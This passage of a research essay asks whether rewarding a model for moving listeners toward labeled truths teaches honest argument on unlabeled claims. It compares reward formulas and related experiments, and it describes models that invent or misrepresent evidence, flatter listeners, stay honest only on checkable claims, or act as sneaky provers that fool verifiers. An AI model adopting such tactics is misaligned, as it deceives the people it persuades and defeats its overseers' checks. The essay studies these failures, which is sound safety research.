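# Does rewarding persuasion toward labeled truths teach honest argument on unlabeled claims?

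## What is truth-conditioned persuasion training, and what would it mean for it to generalize?

Truth-conditioned persuasion training is a way of teaching a language model to move people's beliefs only toward the truth. The model argues with a listener about a claim for which the trainers have a recorded answer, called the label. It earns a reward if the listener ends up closer to the label, and earns nothing or is penalized if the listener ends up further away. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with exactly this reward, though several groups have trained models with closely related ones.

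But people also want advice on questions that have no labeled answers, such as next year's election, a contested medical question or what they owe their parents. Training can't reward a model for arguing toward the truth on these questions, because trainers have no label to check against. A model trained on labeled claims might still argue honestly about them, or it might have learned to be honest only about claims that look like the ones trainers can check.

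### The training loop and the listener

After its first round of training, a language model can continue almost any text. Developers then fine-tune it for a particular job by making further small adjustments to its internal numbers, called weights. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's attempts and adjust the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. They don't have to define a good argument, so the model can learn anything that raises the score.

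In a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used groups of four conversations per scenario to train a small model to persuade simulated people about health, money and work. The method makes models more persuasive. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) trained a small model against a somewhat larger listener model and produced significantly bigger changes in the listener's beliefs.

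Scoring a persuasion attempt requires a number for how strongly the listener believes the claim before and after the attempt. Researchers can get this number from human listeners by asking them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants picked one of two answers to a reasoning question and rated their confidence on a slider from 0% to 100%, then did both again after chatting with an AI advisor for up to five minutes. These ratings need some interpretation, because a participant who thought their answer had only a 30% chance of being right would be expected to pick the other one.

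Training takes thousands of conversations, so the listener is usually another language model. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model in training plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. After each of three exchanges, a second model playing a juror reports a probability of conviction. Liu and colleagues measure the listener's belief more directly. After each reply, they ask the listener a yes/no question in a temporary copy of the conversation, so the persuader never sees the question. Their measure is the probability the listener gives to "yes" minus the probability it gives to "no".

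All these numbers are proxies. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) points out that what people say right after a conversation is short-term evidence and may differ from what they actually believe. When the listener is a model, there is also a risk that arguments that work on it may not work on people, or may work for different reasons.

### The reward

Write p₀ for the listener's probability that the claim is true before the argument and p₁ for the probability after it. Let y be +1 if the label is "true" and −1 if the label is "false". The reward is

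R = y(p₁ − p₀).

The part in brackets is the belief shift. Multiplying it by y gives the signed belief shift, which is positive when the listener moves toward the truth. If an argument raises the listener's belief in a claim from 0.40 to 0.65, the model's reward is +0.25 when the claim is true and −0.25 when it is false.

A softer variant pays nothing, instead of charging a penalty, when the listener moves toward a falsehood: R₀ = max(0, y(p₁ − p₀)). The difference looks minor but changes what the model can learn. Take four attempts at one claim, all starting from a listener at 0.40:

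| Listener ends at | R if the claim is true | R if the claim is false | R₀ if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

With the penalty, the model learns from the false claim that its first attempt was the worst of the four. Under the softer variant, the first attempt ties with the third, so misleading the listener by 25 points scores the same as leaving the listener's belief unchanged. If all four attempts had misled the listener, they would all score zero under this variant, and the model would learn nothing from that claim.

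The variants also differ when the model is unsure. Suppose it assigns the claim a probability q of being true. Its expected reward for raising the listener's belief is (2q − 1)(p₁ − p₀) with the penalty and q(p₁ − p₀) without it. At q = 0.5, the penalized reward gives the model no reason to push the listener's belief in either direction, while the reward without the penalty averages 0.125 for raising it by 0.25, which encourages bluffing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies the more general question of when rewards computed from checkable answers teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and offers a way to check a reward for this before training. Its experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school math, which are quite different from persuasion.

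Even with the penalty, the expected reward at q = 0.6 keeps growing as p₁ rises to 1, so the formula favors leaving a listener certain of a claim to which the model assigns only a 60% probability. Trainers could avoid this by rewarding the reduction in the listener's squared error, which in expectation is largest when the listener ends at exactly q. The simpler formula is still the natural starting point because published experiments already use most of it.

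Wei and colleagues come closest. Their reward is the juror's final belief minus the initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. This reward doesn't depend on y, so the prosecutor gets a higher reward for a more convinced juror whether or not the defendant did it. Older work on debate, in which two speakers argue opposite answers before a judge, also rewarded persuasion whether or not the answer was correct. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) scored human debaters according to the probability the judge gave their side, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a judge model's confidence in the defended side as the training reward.

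Those debate rewards depend on the listener's final belief rather than on how much it changed. Liu and colleagues argue for using the change, because a reward based on final belief would also reward a persuader for receptiveness the listener already had. They also note that the starting belief, p₀, cancels out when the algorithm compares attempts on the same scenario, because every attempt starts from the same belief. So p₀ matters mainly for comparing results across claims and listeners.

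### Who picks the side

The formula doesn't specify who decides which position the model argues. In assigned-side training, the setup assigns the position. Jones and colleagues, for example, instructed their AI advisor to defend a given answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which studied disputed COVID-19 claims, the lone AI consultant argued for a random answer that had a 50% chance of being correct. In chosen-side training, the model picks its own position, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where debaters argue for their own positions from the start and never have to defend one they believe is false.

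When a model is assigned a false side, the truth-conditioned reward conflicts with its instructions. Arguing that side well lowers its reward, and it earns the most reward by arguing so badly, or conceding so much, that the listener moves the other way. Letting the model choose its side removes this conflict and also shows which side it picks without instruction.

But a model doesn't always choose the side it believes, because its choice can also depend on the audience. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) asked models which stance they would defend on questions without an objective answer, and found them more persuasive when the stance they argued matched their prior beliefs. However, models became substantially more likely to switch stances when told about a judge whose outlook opposed their original one.

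### Where the aim comes from

Barnes's essay argued that it is worryingly easy to train a model to persuade. A developer can pay people to chat with a model and then report their opinions. By her estimate, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Training a model to explain things correctly is much harder to scale, because domain experts have to check each explanation. She recommended that AI developers work on narrowing this gap.

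Finnveden (2024) calls the positive goal "asymmetric persuasion" in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay on how AI could improve or damage people's ability to form accurate beliefs. He wants AI to be good at persuading people of true things relative to how good it is at persuading people of anything, because it is typically better for people to believe true things. Like Barnes, he observes that it is easier to tell whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

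Truth-conditioned training tries to get around this by keeping Barnes's easily collected signal, whether the listener's view shifted, and using an existing label to determine whether that shift is rewarded or penalized. An expert or an archive supplies the answer once, and the trainers can reuse it for any number of conversations. But the label covers only the conclusion, and no expert checks the argument, so this method closes only part of the gap that Barnes described, and only on labeled claims.

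Finnveden's goal needs a number before anyone can test for it. Call it persuasion asymmetry:

A = (average shift toward the argued claim when it is true) − (average shift toward the argued claim when it is false).

A model that moves listeners 0.20 toward the true claims it argues for and 0.05 toward the false ones has an asymmetry of 0.15. Jones and colleagues measured the same kind of difference, which they called "truth advantage", and found only limited evidence for it.

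This differs from Finnveden's main wording in two ways. First, he compares persuading people of true things with persuading them of "anything", which includes true things. If half of all argued claims are true, his comparison gives half of A, here 0.075. (Elsewhere in the essay he compares true beliefs directly with false ones, as the formula does.) Second, he asks how capable an AI is of persuading, whereas A averages over what a model did in a particular setup. A model that can argue well for falsehoods could still have a large A if it argued for them weakly in that setup.

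In assigned-side training, if the setup assigns true and false claims equally often, the average reward R is half of the asymmetry A, so training on R is training for asymmetry. In chosen-side training, A can be undefined, because a model that only picks true claims has no false ones to average over. The average signed belief shift is then the better score.

### Claims without labels

Here, honest arguing means arguing only for what the model itself takes to be true, with arguments it does not expect to mislead. The second condition is needed because misleading arguments can also persuade people of true claims. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) separates rational persuasion, which works openly through reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. The reward does not depend on which of these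 the model uses. An invented citation that raises a listener's belief in a true claim from 0.40 to 0.65 earns the same +0.25 as a sound argument with the same effect, and other habits besides honesty can also earn full reward.

"What the model takes to be true" also needs a definition. Jones and Bergen describe a live dispute over whether language models have beliefs at all. For testing, the phrase can mean the answer the model gives when someone asks it plainly and it has nobody to persuade. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they asked their prosecutor models whether particular fabricated statements were accurate. The models wrongly accepted more of them when asked in role, in the middle of the trial, than when asked outside it. A test of honesty should therefore use the model's answers outside the argument as its baseline.

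Unlabeled claims come in at least four kinds, and honesty asks for somewhat different things in each.

Some claims have no label today but will get one later, such as a claim that a bill will pass by next summer. The model can hardly "take it to be true" outright, so arguing honestly means arguing from the probability it actually assigns to the claim, without leaving the listener more confident than that. These claims are useful to researchers because they can grade the model's work once the outcome is known, although Finnveden expects no ground truth to train on for forecasts more than a year out.

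Other questions have answers that only experts know, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a scan shows a tumor. Honesty requires the same thing here in principle, but the incentive to be dishonest is stronger, because the listener can't check the reasoning and a plausible wrong reason may persuade them more effectively than the real one. An honest model gives the reasons that actually support the claim. It can simplify those reasons, but it doesn't replace them with more convincing ones.

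Other questions remain in dispute even among informed people who have looked at the evidence. An honest model may take a side on them, but it has to tell the listener that the dispute exists and what the best evidence against its side is. Public controversy alone does not put a claim in this group. The COVID-19 study, for example, scored its judges against factual ground truth on claims that divided the public. Which claims belong in the group also changes, and Jones and Bergen warn that any working notion of truth is provisional and likely to carry the research community's biases. Training on a disputed claim with a label may teach the model the labeler's opinion.

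Finally, some questions may have no fact of the matter, as some philosophers hold about ethics or taste. A reader's comment under Barnes's essay said the gap between training to persuade and training to explain is probably widest in philosophy. Labelers can still easily say whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but we have little idea what would make the argument correct. If a question has no true answer, y has no value, now or later, and "arguing only for what it takes to be true" becomes less applicable as a standard. A weaker standard would still require the model to get the factual premises right, defend only positions it would also endorse when asked plainly, and avoid presenting the question as settled.

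### Two ways the training could turn out

Training might produce a model with a general disposition to argue honestly. Such a model has learned, in effect, to work out what it takes to be true and argue for that, whether or not a label exists. Training might instead produce a model that argues honestly only about claims that look checkable. This model would argue faithfully about boiling points and court records, but say whatever moves the listener on a question about next decade's economy. Both models could earn the same reward throughout training. Jones and Bergen's term "strategic deception" would fit the second model if it misleads selectively, producing true or false output depending on which works better. Alternatively, the second model may never have learned what to do without the familiar cues.

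To tell the two apart, we have to separate a disposition, what the model does when free to choose, from a capability, what it could do if told to. A model that argues honestly about an unlabeled claim after being instructed to be honest has shown the capability, which hardly anyone doubts. There is fairly direct evidence that a model can have the capability without the disposition. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor models extra training in spotting fabricated evidence. The models became nearly perfect at it, but still used about as many misaligned tactics per game in the courtroom as before. These were small models trained with a reward that did not depend on the truth, so the result may not carry over to truth-conditioned training. It does mean that testing whether a model can recognize dishonest argument is no substitute for observing what it argues when it picks its own side.

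## What different habits would earn the same reward in training?

Trainers can't tell from the reward whether a model has learned to argue honestly. At least five habits, including general honesty and selective honesty, would earn the same or nearly the same reward on labeled claims but lead to very different behavior on unlabeled ones. Researchers call such a habit a policy, a rule that determines what the model does in each situation.

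### Five habits and one unlabeled claim

Suppose a manager asks a trained model whether a four-day week would raise her company's output. This claim has no label. When asked plainly, the model gives it a 30% chance of being true. The manager hopes it is true, and the people who wrote the training labels would probably have marked it true.

An honest arguer works out what it thinks is true and argues for that. It would tell the manager that the change probably won't raise output, give the reasons that led it to that conclusion, and leave her about as unsure as the arguer itself is.

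A label predictor works out how the labelers would label a claim and argues for that answer. When a claim is labeled correctly, it argues for the same side as an honest model. There is no label for whether a four-day week would raise output, so the model would argue for the answer the labelers would have given, which is that output will rise.

A selectively honest model argues honestly only when a claim looks checkable. Otherwise it follows some other habit, such as saying whatever will persuade the listener most or flattering her. For example, it might tell a manager that her idea is excellent.

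An advocate argues well for any side it is given. If a consultant who sells four-day-week programs sets the model up to argue for them, the manager will hear a strong case in favor. A rival consultant could set it up to argue just as strongly against them.

Finally, a model could pick the side it believes and support it with misleading arguments. It would tell the manager that output probably won't rise and cite a study that doesn't exist. This habit concerns the arguments rather than the choice of side, so a model with one of the other habits, such as a label predictor, can have it too.

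The table shows each habit's reward in percentage points of belief shift, assuming that every label is correct, the model knows every answer, and an ordinary argument moves the listener 20 points.

| Habit | Reward when assigned only true sides | Reward when choosing its own side | What the manager hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest arguing | 20 | 20 | Output probably won't rise, with the model's real reasons |
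| Label prediction | 20 | 20 | Output will rise, as the labelers would have said |
| Selective honesty | 20 | 20 | Whatever pleases or moves her |
| Advocacy | 20 | 0, if it picks sides at random | Whichever side someone assigned |
| Misleading toward the truth | 20 or more | 20 or more | Output probably won't rise, with misleading support |

A model that uses misleading arguments as well as fair ones may earn the same reward as an honest model, or more, because it has more arguments to choose from and some of the extra ones may work well. Wei and colleagues checked 8,800 attempts to persuade their model juror for 42 persuasion strategies. After adjusting for how easy each case and prompt made persuasion, they found that misrepresenting the evidence, pressuring the juror to change its belief and inventing evidence were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger belief shifts.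 Some fair strategies, such as logical appeals, also did well. These are correlations from a single model juror, so they don't establish that misleading arguments work better on people, but they suggest that a reward based on belief shift does little to favor fair strategies.

### Assigned sides and chosen sides

Advocacy earns full reward only when the setup always assigns the true side. Moving the listener toward the assigned side then also moves the listener toward the truth, so the truth condition has no effect and the reward becomes an ordinary persuasion reward, like the one Wei and colleagues used. The model can earn full reward without assessing whether the claim is true.

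This setup can even work against honesty, because no model knows every answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a debater assigned the true answer may not believe it. Suppose a model disbelieves 10% of the true claims it is assigned. An advocate still earns 20 points on each of them. An honest arguer that admits its doubts and doesn't shift the listener's belief earns nothing on those claims, so its average falls to 18. The model might also learn that its assigned claims are always true, and start believing whatever it is assigned. It would then be sincere, but the manager would still hear only what the consultant wanted.

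Rewarding good arguments instead of belief shifts might not help. Carro and colleagues had a judge model compare pairs of arguments written by a single model. The judge rated the arguments that went against that model's prior beliefs as higher quality, particularly for clarity and relevance.

In chosen-side training, the model picks a side before arguing for it, and picking the wrong side turns a 20-point gain into a 20-point loss. A model that picks the labeled side 80% of the time averages 12 points per claim, and one that picks it 90% of the time averages 16. The reward therefore depends on the model using information about the answer, and the most readily available source is its own judgment of what is true. The model also earns more if that judgment improves.

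But models may start out basing their stance on the listener's views instead. Those in the experiments by Carro and colleagues often chose the stance that suited the judge. The researchers had first established each model's own stance by asking every question five times and then rephrasing it. They discarded questions on which any model's answer changed, and the 145 that remained were mostly moral dilemmas. Truth-conditioned training would penalize siding with the listener on labeled claims whenever the listener is wrong, so the model should learn not to do so on those claims. It would not penalize siding with the listener on moral dilemmas, which have no labels. A model that dropped the habit only where it reduced reward would be selectively honest.

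### How wrong labels favor label prediction

Choosing sides still doesn't separate honest arguing from label prediction, and mistakes in the labels favor the latter. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the model always moves the listener 20 points toward the side it argues. A perfect label predictor argues for the label every time and earns 20 points per claim. A perfectly informed honest arguer argues for the truth, so it gains 20 points on 97% of claims and loses 20 on the rest:

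0.97 × 20 − 0.03 × 20 = 18.8.

More generally, if a fraction e of labels are wrong and the usual shift is s, the honest arguer earns (1 − 2e)s, which is 2es less than it would earn if every label were correct. Here the difference is 1.2 points per claim, even though the arguer knows every answer.

The honest arguer probably can't make up the difference by being more convincing, even though models tend to persuade better when they argue for what they believe. A label predictor with the same knowledge also argues for what it believes on the 97% of claims with correct labels. It argues against its beliefs only on the other 3%, where even a 5-point shift toward the label is better than the 20-point loss the honest arguer takes.

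A better objection is that the label predictor gains only from errors it can predict. If the errors are random slips, such as a clerk ticking the wrong box, its best guess at the label is the truth, and both models earn 18.8. Errors are predictable when labelers share a misconception or copy from the same outdated textbook. If the label predictor can predict a third of the errors, it earns 19.2 and its advantage shrinks to 0.4 points.

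Training also can't reinforce the better-rewarded habit until the model happens to try it. On correctly labeled claims the two habits produce the same arguments, so only wrong labels can favor one over the other. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task, can learn from this difference only if some attempts argue for the wrong label and others don't. Suppose the model makes four attempts per claim and each has a 5% chance of arguing for the wrong label. About 19% of the groups for mislabeled claims will then contain at least one such attempt. In a run of 10,000 claims with 300 wrong labels, that is about 56 groups in which arguing for a falsehood earns more reward than arguing for the truth. This might be too few to matter, but each one makes similar attempts more likely later.

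### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the same ambiguity in a setting without persuasion. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its internal calculations might reflect that a thief has tampered with the camera, even though the video looks normal. Trainers therefore add a "reporter", a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on scenes that people understand well enough to label.

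Two different reporters would fit those labels perfectly. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, and reports that. They agree on every easy scene. But if a thief steals the diamond and fakes the video, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues didn't think it was obvious which one training would produce. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular explanation of the problem, compares the outcome to a coin flip. But if the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage, because it reproduces those mistakes.

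Honest arguing corresponds to the direct translator, and label prediction to the human simulator. The match is imperfect because in the vault story, the person who supplies the labels and the person who needs the answers understand the world the same way. In persuasion training, the labeler and the listener may think quite differently. A model could simulate the labeler to choose a side and the listener to choose its arguments. Even an honest persuader has to anticipate what the listener will understand, so this training probably makes the model better at simulating people, whatever else it teaches.

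The harm from predicting labels depends on the kind of unlabeled claim. If the claim is that a bill will pass by next summer, the label will come from the vote itself, so predicting the label is nearly the same as predicting the truth. On a proof that only specialists can check, a label predictor would argue for the verdict it predicts the labelers will give, including their likely mistakes. On an ethical question, it could present the labelers' moral views as established fact.

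Better labels would help. Christiano and colleagues considered having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people watching the video, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates those viewers would get the scenes wrong. For persuasion, trainers could take labels from resolved forecasts or people with inside knowledge instead of general opinion.

Christiano and colleagues also found that this could fail if the reporter simulates a better-informed human who thinks of every trick the operator might have tried. That reporter would pass all of training and still miss a theft that relied on physics no human understands. In persuasion, the equivalent would be a model that argues for whatever answer a very well-informed person would record. That might be good enough for most of today's unlabeled claims. It would fail where the model has learned something that no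 labeler could work out, and such cases should become more common as models improve.

They weren't very worried about label errors. If training favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect, they argued, it would still do so when there were few enough mistakes, though they didn't say how many would be too many. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would clearly be tolerable. The 3% in the example above is far higher. Training might still favor the direct translator at that rate, but their argument doesn't show that it would.

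One of their suggestions for reducing errors is to have another AI point out how each label might be wrong, then leave out the claims people are no longer confident about. But in persuasion training, removing every claim that someone could reasonably doubt leaves only the most clear-cut ones, and training on those alone does little to make a model's honesty extend to contested questions.

### Truthfulness and honesty

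Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate properties that people often run together. In their definitions, a system is truthful if what it states is true, honest if it believes what it states, and undeluded if what it believes is true:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

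An honest system is truthful only when its beliefs are correct. Truth-conditioned training rewards moving listeners toward true conclusions, to the extent that the labels are right, but it never rewards honesty directly. An honest arguer with a mistaken belief loses 20 points, while a dishonest one that happens to argue for the labeled answer gains 20.

Evans and colleagues also distinguish this narrow truthfulness from a broader kind, which includes not using true statements to mislead. A model that persuades the manager with three accurate but badly unrepresentative case studies has said nothing false and nothing it disbelieves, so it meets their definition of honesty. But it fails the stricter standard of honest arguing, which also rules out arguments the model expects to mislead.

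They also point out that a system that has to be honest can still state a falsehood if it comes to believe it, and that training can encourage this by accident if it rewards both honesty and false statements. So wrong labels might give an honest arguer false beliefs instead of turning it into a label predictor. It would then earn the full 20 points while sincerely arguing for the errors. Comparing its arguments with its plain answers wouldn't reveal this, because the two would agree. Something like this may have happened to the prosecutor models trained by Wei and colleagues, which became worse during training at recognizing the same fabricated statements as false.

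Honesty also doesn't guarantee that a model has examined the evidence on a disputed question. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post about experiments on how models reason, illustrates this with an imaginary language model from 1543 that learned mostly from church texts. When asked whether Copernicus is right, it answers that he is wrong because the Pope disagrees. The model believes this, so the answer is honest, but it hasn't examined the evidence. An honest arguer that absorbed its views from the same sources as its labelers will say much the same things as a label predictor.

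### Which habit would training find first?

When several habits earn the same reward, the one the model learns depends on training's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some habits over others. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the better attempts rather than comparing every possible policy and picking the best, so it tends to favor habits the model already has.

One argument for expecting honesty is that it is simpler. The model already has to work out what is true to choose sides well, and it needs no further step to argue for that. A label predictor also needs a model of the labelers and their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about their reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to match human concepts to the AI's own.

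They reply that this advantage may not last. Human reasoning stays about as complicated as it is now, while an AI's understanding can keep growing and become less like ours. At some point, translating that understanding into human terms could become harder than simulating a human. They considered penalizing reporters for being complex, being slow or giving inconsistent answers, and suggested a way reporters could get around each penalty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describes rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but notes that a human simulator could earn this reward by adding randomness to its answers.

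These objections prove less than they may seem to, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however rare. They also considered it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. Simplicity seems to be a modest reason to expect honesty from today's models.

Habits from pretraining, the first round of training on large amounts of text, may matter more. A language model learns there to predict what people write, which is nearly the same task as predicting what a labeler would write. In that sense, every language model starts with much of a human simulator. Jones and Bergen add that the training text contains plenty of rhetoric and emotional language, from which models can learn to imitate persuasion. This gives advocacy and flattery a head start too.

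On the other hand, the same text contains many people sincerely explaining what they think, and developers usually train assistants to answer questions accurately before training them for more specialized jobs. If a model starts persuasion training with a habit of honesty, every correct label on a claim it understands will reinforce that habit. A model's initial habits could therefore matter more than the reward formula, and results from one model may not apply to another that began with different habits.

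Selective honesty seems to require the additional ability to tell checkable claims from uncheckable ones. This ability earns nothing on the labeled set, because every claim there is checkable. Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters with arbitrary exceptions, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". They expected ordinary techniques that favor simpler models to rule these out.

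But a model could become selectively honest without learning a rule with an exception. Training might change how it argues about claims like the labeled ones and leave its other habits as they were, which would require no detector. The dividing line is also less arbitrary than a calendar year, since people write differently in encyclopedias and in opinion columns. And telling claims apart can start to increase the model's reward if developers also train it on open-ended questions using ratings from users, because flattery might earn more on those questions while accuracy earns more on labeled ones.

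A model could also learn to be honest with some listeners and not others. Evans and colleagues warn that a conversational AI could deceive the people who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who would notice the deception. If the listener in training is usually well informed, the model may never learn how to treat one who isn't.

Trainers have the most control over the variety of the labeled set. If it includes court records, chemistry, medical findings and resolved forecasts, honesty is less likely to become tied to any one subject or style. A single habit that works everywhere may also be easier to learn than a separate one for each subject. But every claim in the set is still one that somebody was able to label. Trainers can weaken that cue, though not remove it completely, by including claims that look impossible to check but have answers on file.

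*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives some reason for caution about how much variety helps. In its experiments on several aspects of truth-seeking, such as avoiding confirmation bias and holding consistent beliefs, training on one measure either failed to improve results on another or made them worse about half the time. In a separate comparison of system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at reviewing academic papers.

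One encouraging exception was a method that rewarded models for raising the considerations people had raised when answering questions from Reddit debates, books and research papers. It produced very large improvements on other subjects and measures. The varied questions may have contributed, although the post attributes the gains to the model's ability to use much longer reasoning. The post also calls the work preliminary, and none of the experiments measured whether models persuade honestly.

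Variety does much less to discourage label prediction, because a model can learn to predict many kinds of labels as easily as one. To penalize it, trainers would need claims that most labelers would have gotten wrong and that later evidence settled. On each of these, a model that simulates ordinary opinion loses 20 points, while an honest arguer that has the correct answer gains 20. But if the correction is already in the model's training text, a label predictor can learn to predict the corrected answer. Label prediction would be most strongly discouraged by claims whose truth the model can work out before anyone has written it down, and trainers can use those only after an answer arrives.

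## What have experiments with rewards for convincing others found?

No one seems to have published a test of training a speaker by rewarding persuasion toward labeled truths, so the nearest evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. Some reward a speaker when its listener ends up right, and a few of those also test the speaker on unfamiliar kinds of question. Others reward the speaker for changing the listener's mind, whether or not the change is toward the truth.

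Rewarding persuasion only when the claim is true generally leaves listeners better informed, sometimes on new kinds of question too. Small models rewarded for persuasion regardless of truth have learned to make up evidence. Neither reward measures whether the arguments are fair, which seems to require a separate reward.

### Rewarding the speaker when the listener is right

The closest reward comes from work on a different problem: language models often produce wrong answers worded with complete certainty. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, to write paragraphs that help a reader forecast the answer to a related question. The reader uses the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one.

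Unlike the signed belief shift, this reward discourages a model from leaving its reader more confident than the model is. If the model gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, its average reward is highest, at about −0.67, when the reader also ends up at 60%, and drops to about −1.23 if the reader ends up at 95%.

Band and colleagues first sampled many paragraphs from the model on the same topic and had another model summarize them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the samples gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary would include both, with those confidences. They then trained the model to write such summaries directly, and after that trained it with the reward.

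Readers of the trained model's paragraphs made significantly better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from models trained for factual accuracy, and the two sets of paragraphs were about equally accurate. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, answers given a 60% probability are right 60% of the time.) The model was trained on a single question-answering dataset, but the improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, a task it had not been trained on.

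This is the most encouraging evidence that truth-conditioned training generalizes, but it doesn't extend to contested claims. The test questions had recorded answers, so they were held-out claims. The model was also informing its readers rather than arguing for a position. Because the first stage had already taught it to state its confidence, the reward may not explain all of the transfer. A label predictor could also do just as well, because the recorded answers determine the score.

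Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a cruder measure of belief. A speaker model answers a trivia question, and a listener model decides whether to accept the answer. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it already knew and deleted the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to judge mostly by how sure the speaker sounded. They then ranked the possible outcomes:

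- Best: the listener accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one.
- Worse: the listener rejects a correct answer.
- Worst: the listener accepts an incorrect answer.

Researchers generated ten responses to each of 10,000 questions and trained the speaker model to prefer the better-ranked ones. In a test on 100 trivia questions, people who read the trained model's answers accepted 47% fewer incorrect ones, without rejecting significantly more correct ones. The model hedged more when its confidence was low, and output "I don't know" more often when it was likely to be wrong.

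Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, folk beliefs and conspiracy theories. Truthfulness rose by 28 percentage points. A model that had learned to repeat popular opinion, the crudest way to predict labels, should do badly on these questions, so the gain is some evidence that the models hadn't learned to do that. However, some of the gain may have come from declining to answer, which avoids stating falsehoods. Corrections to famous misconceptions are also common in the text that models learn from.

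*LACIE* illustrates how a reward can favor correct conclusions without favoring fair support for them. Before training, the models often made their answers more convincing with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the theater. An answer with an invented memory gets the top rank if it is correct and the listener accepts it. After training, the models signaled certainty with an authoritative tone and extra detail when they were correct, but the ranking did not depend on whether the details were true.

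A third experiment, *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), trained a model to predict which image people will prefer. Half of the main reward depended on choosing the right image. The other half depended on how far above 50% a separate model, the listener, put the probability of the right image after reading the reasoning with the final answer removed. Adding the listener improved accuracy on data both like and unlike the training set. But the labels were people's preferences, so the whole task was to predict what people would say, and the result doesn't show whether a model would disagree with labelers when they were wrong.

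### The prover-verifier game

The fullest study of a reward for being both convincing and correct is OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to get large models to write solutions that people can check. The researchers first trained a model only to answer grade-school math problems correctly. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. As this training went on, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

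The alternative they tried is a game between two models. A "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover plays two roles, which the researchers assign at random through its instructions. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier. Each round works like this:

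1. The researchers train a fresh verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. They train a fresh prover against this verifier in both roles, using a separate half of the problems.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the next verifier's examples, so that each verifier learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones.

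They tried several rewards for the prover. The one that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Here is how it would treat four solutions with invented scores that average 0.5:

| Verifier's score | Score minus average | Helpful reward if correct | Helpful reward if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
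| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the sneaky role, the last two columns swap. For solutions that convince the verifier more than average, the reward works like the signed belief shift, in that a more convincing solution gains the model more if it is right and loses it more if it is wrong. Solutions that convince the verifier less than average all get −1, even correct ones, so a correct but unconvincing solution can get a lower reward (−1) than a mildly convincing wrong one (−0.5).

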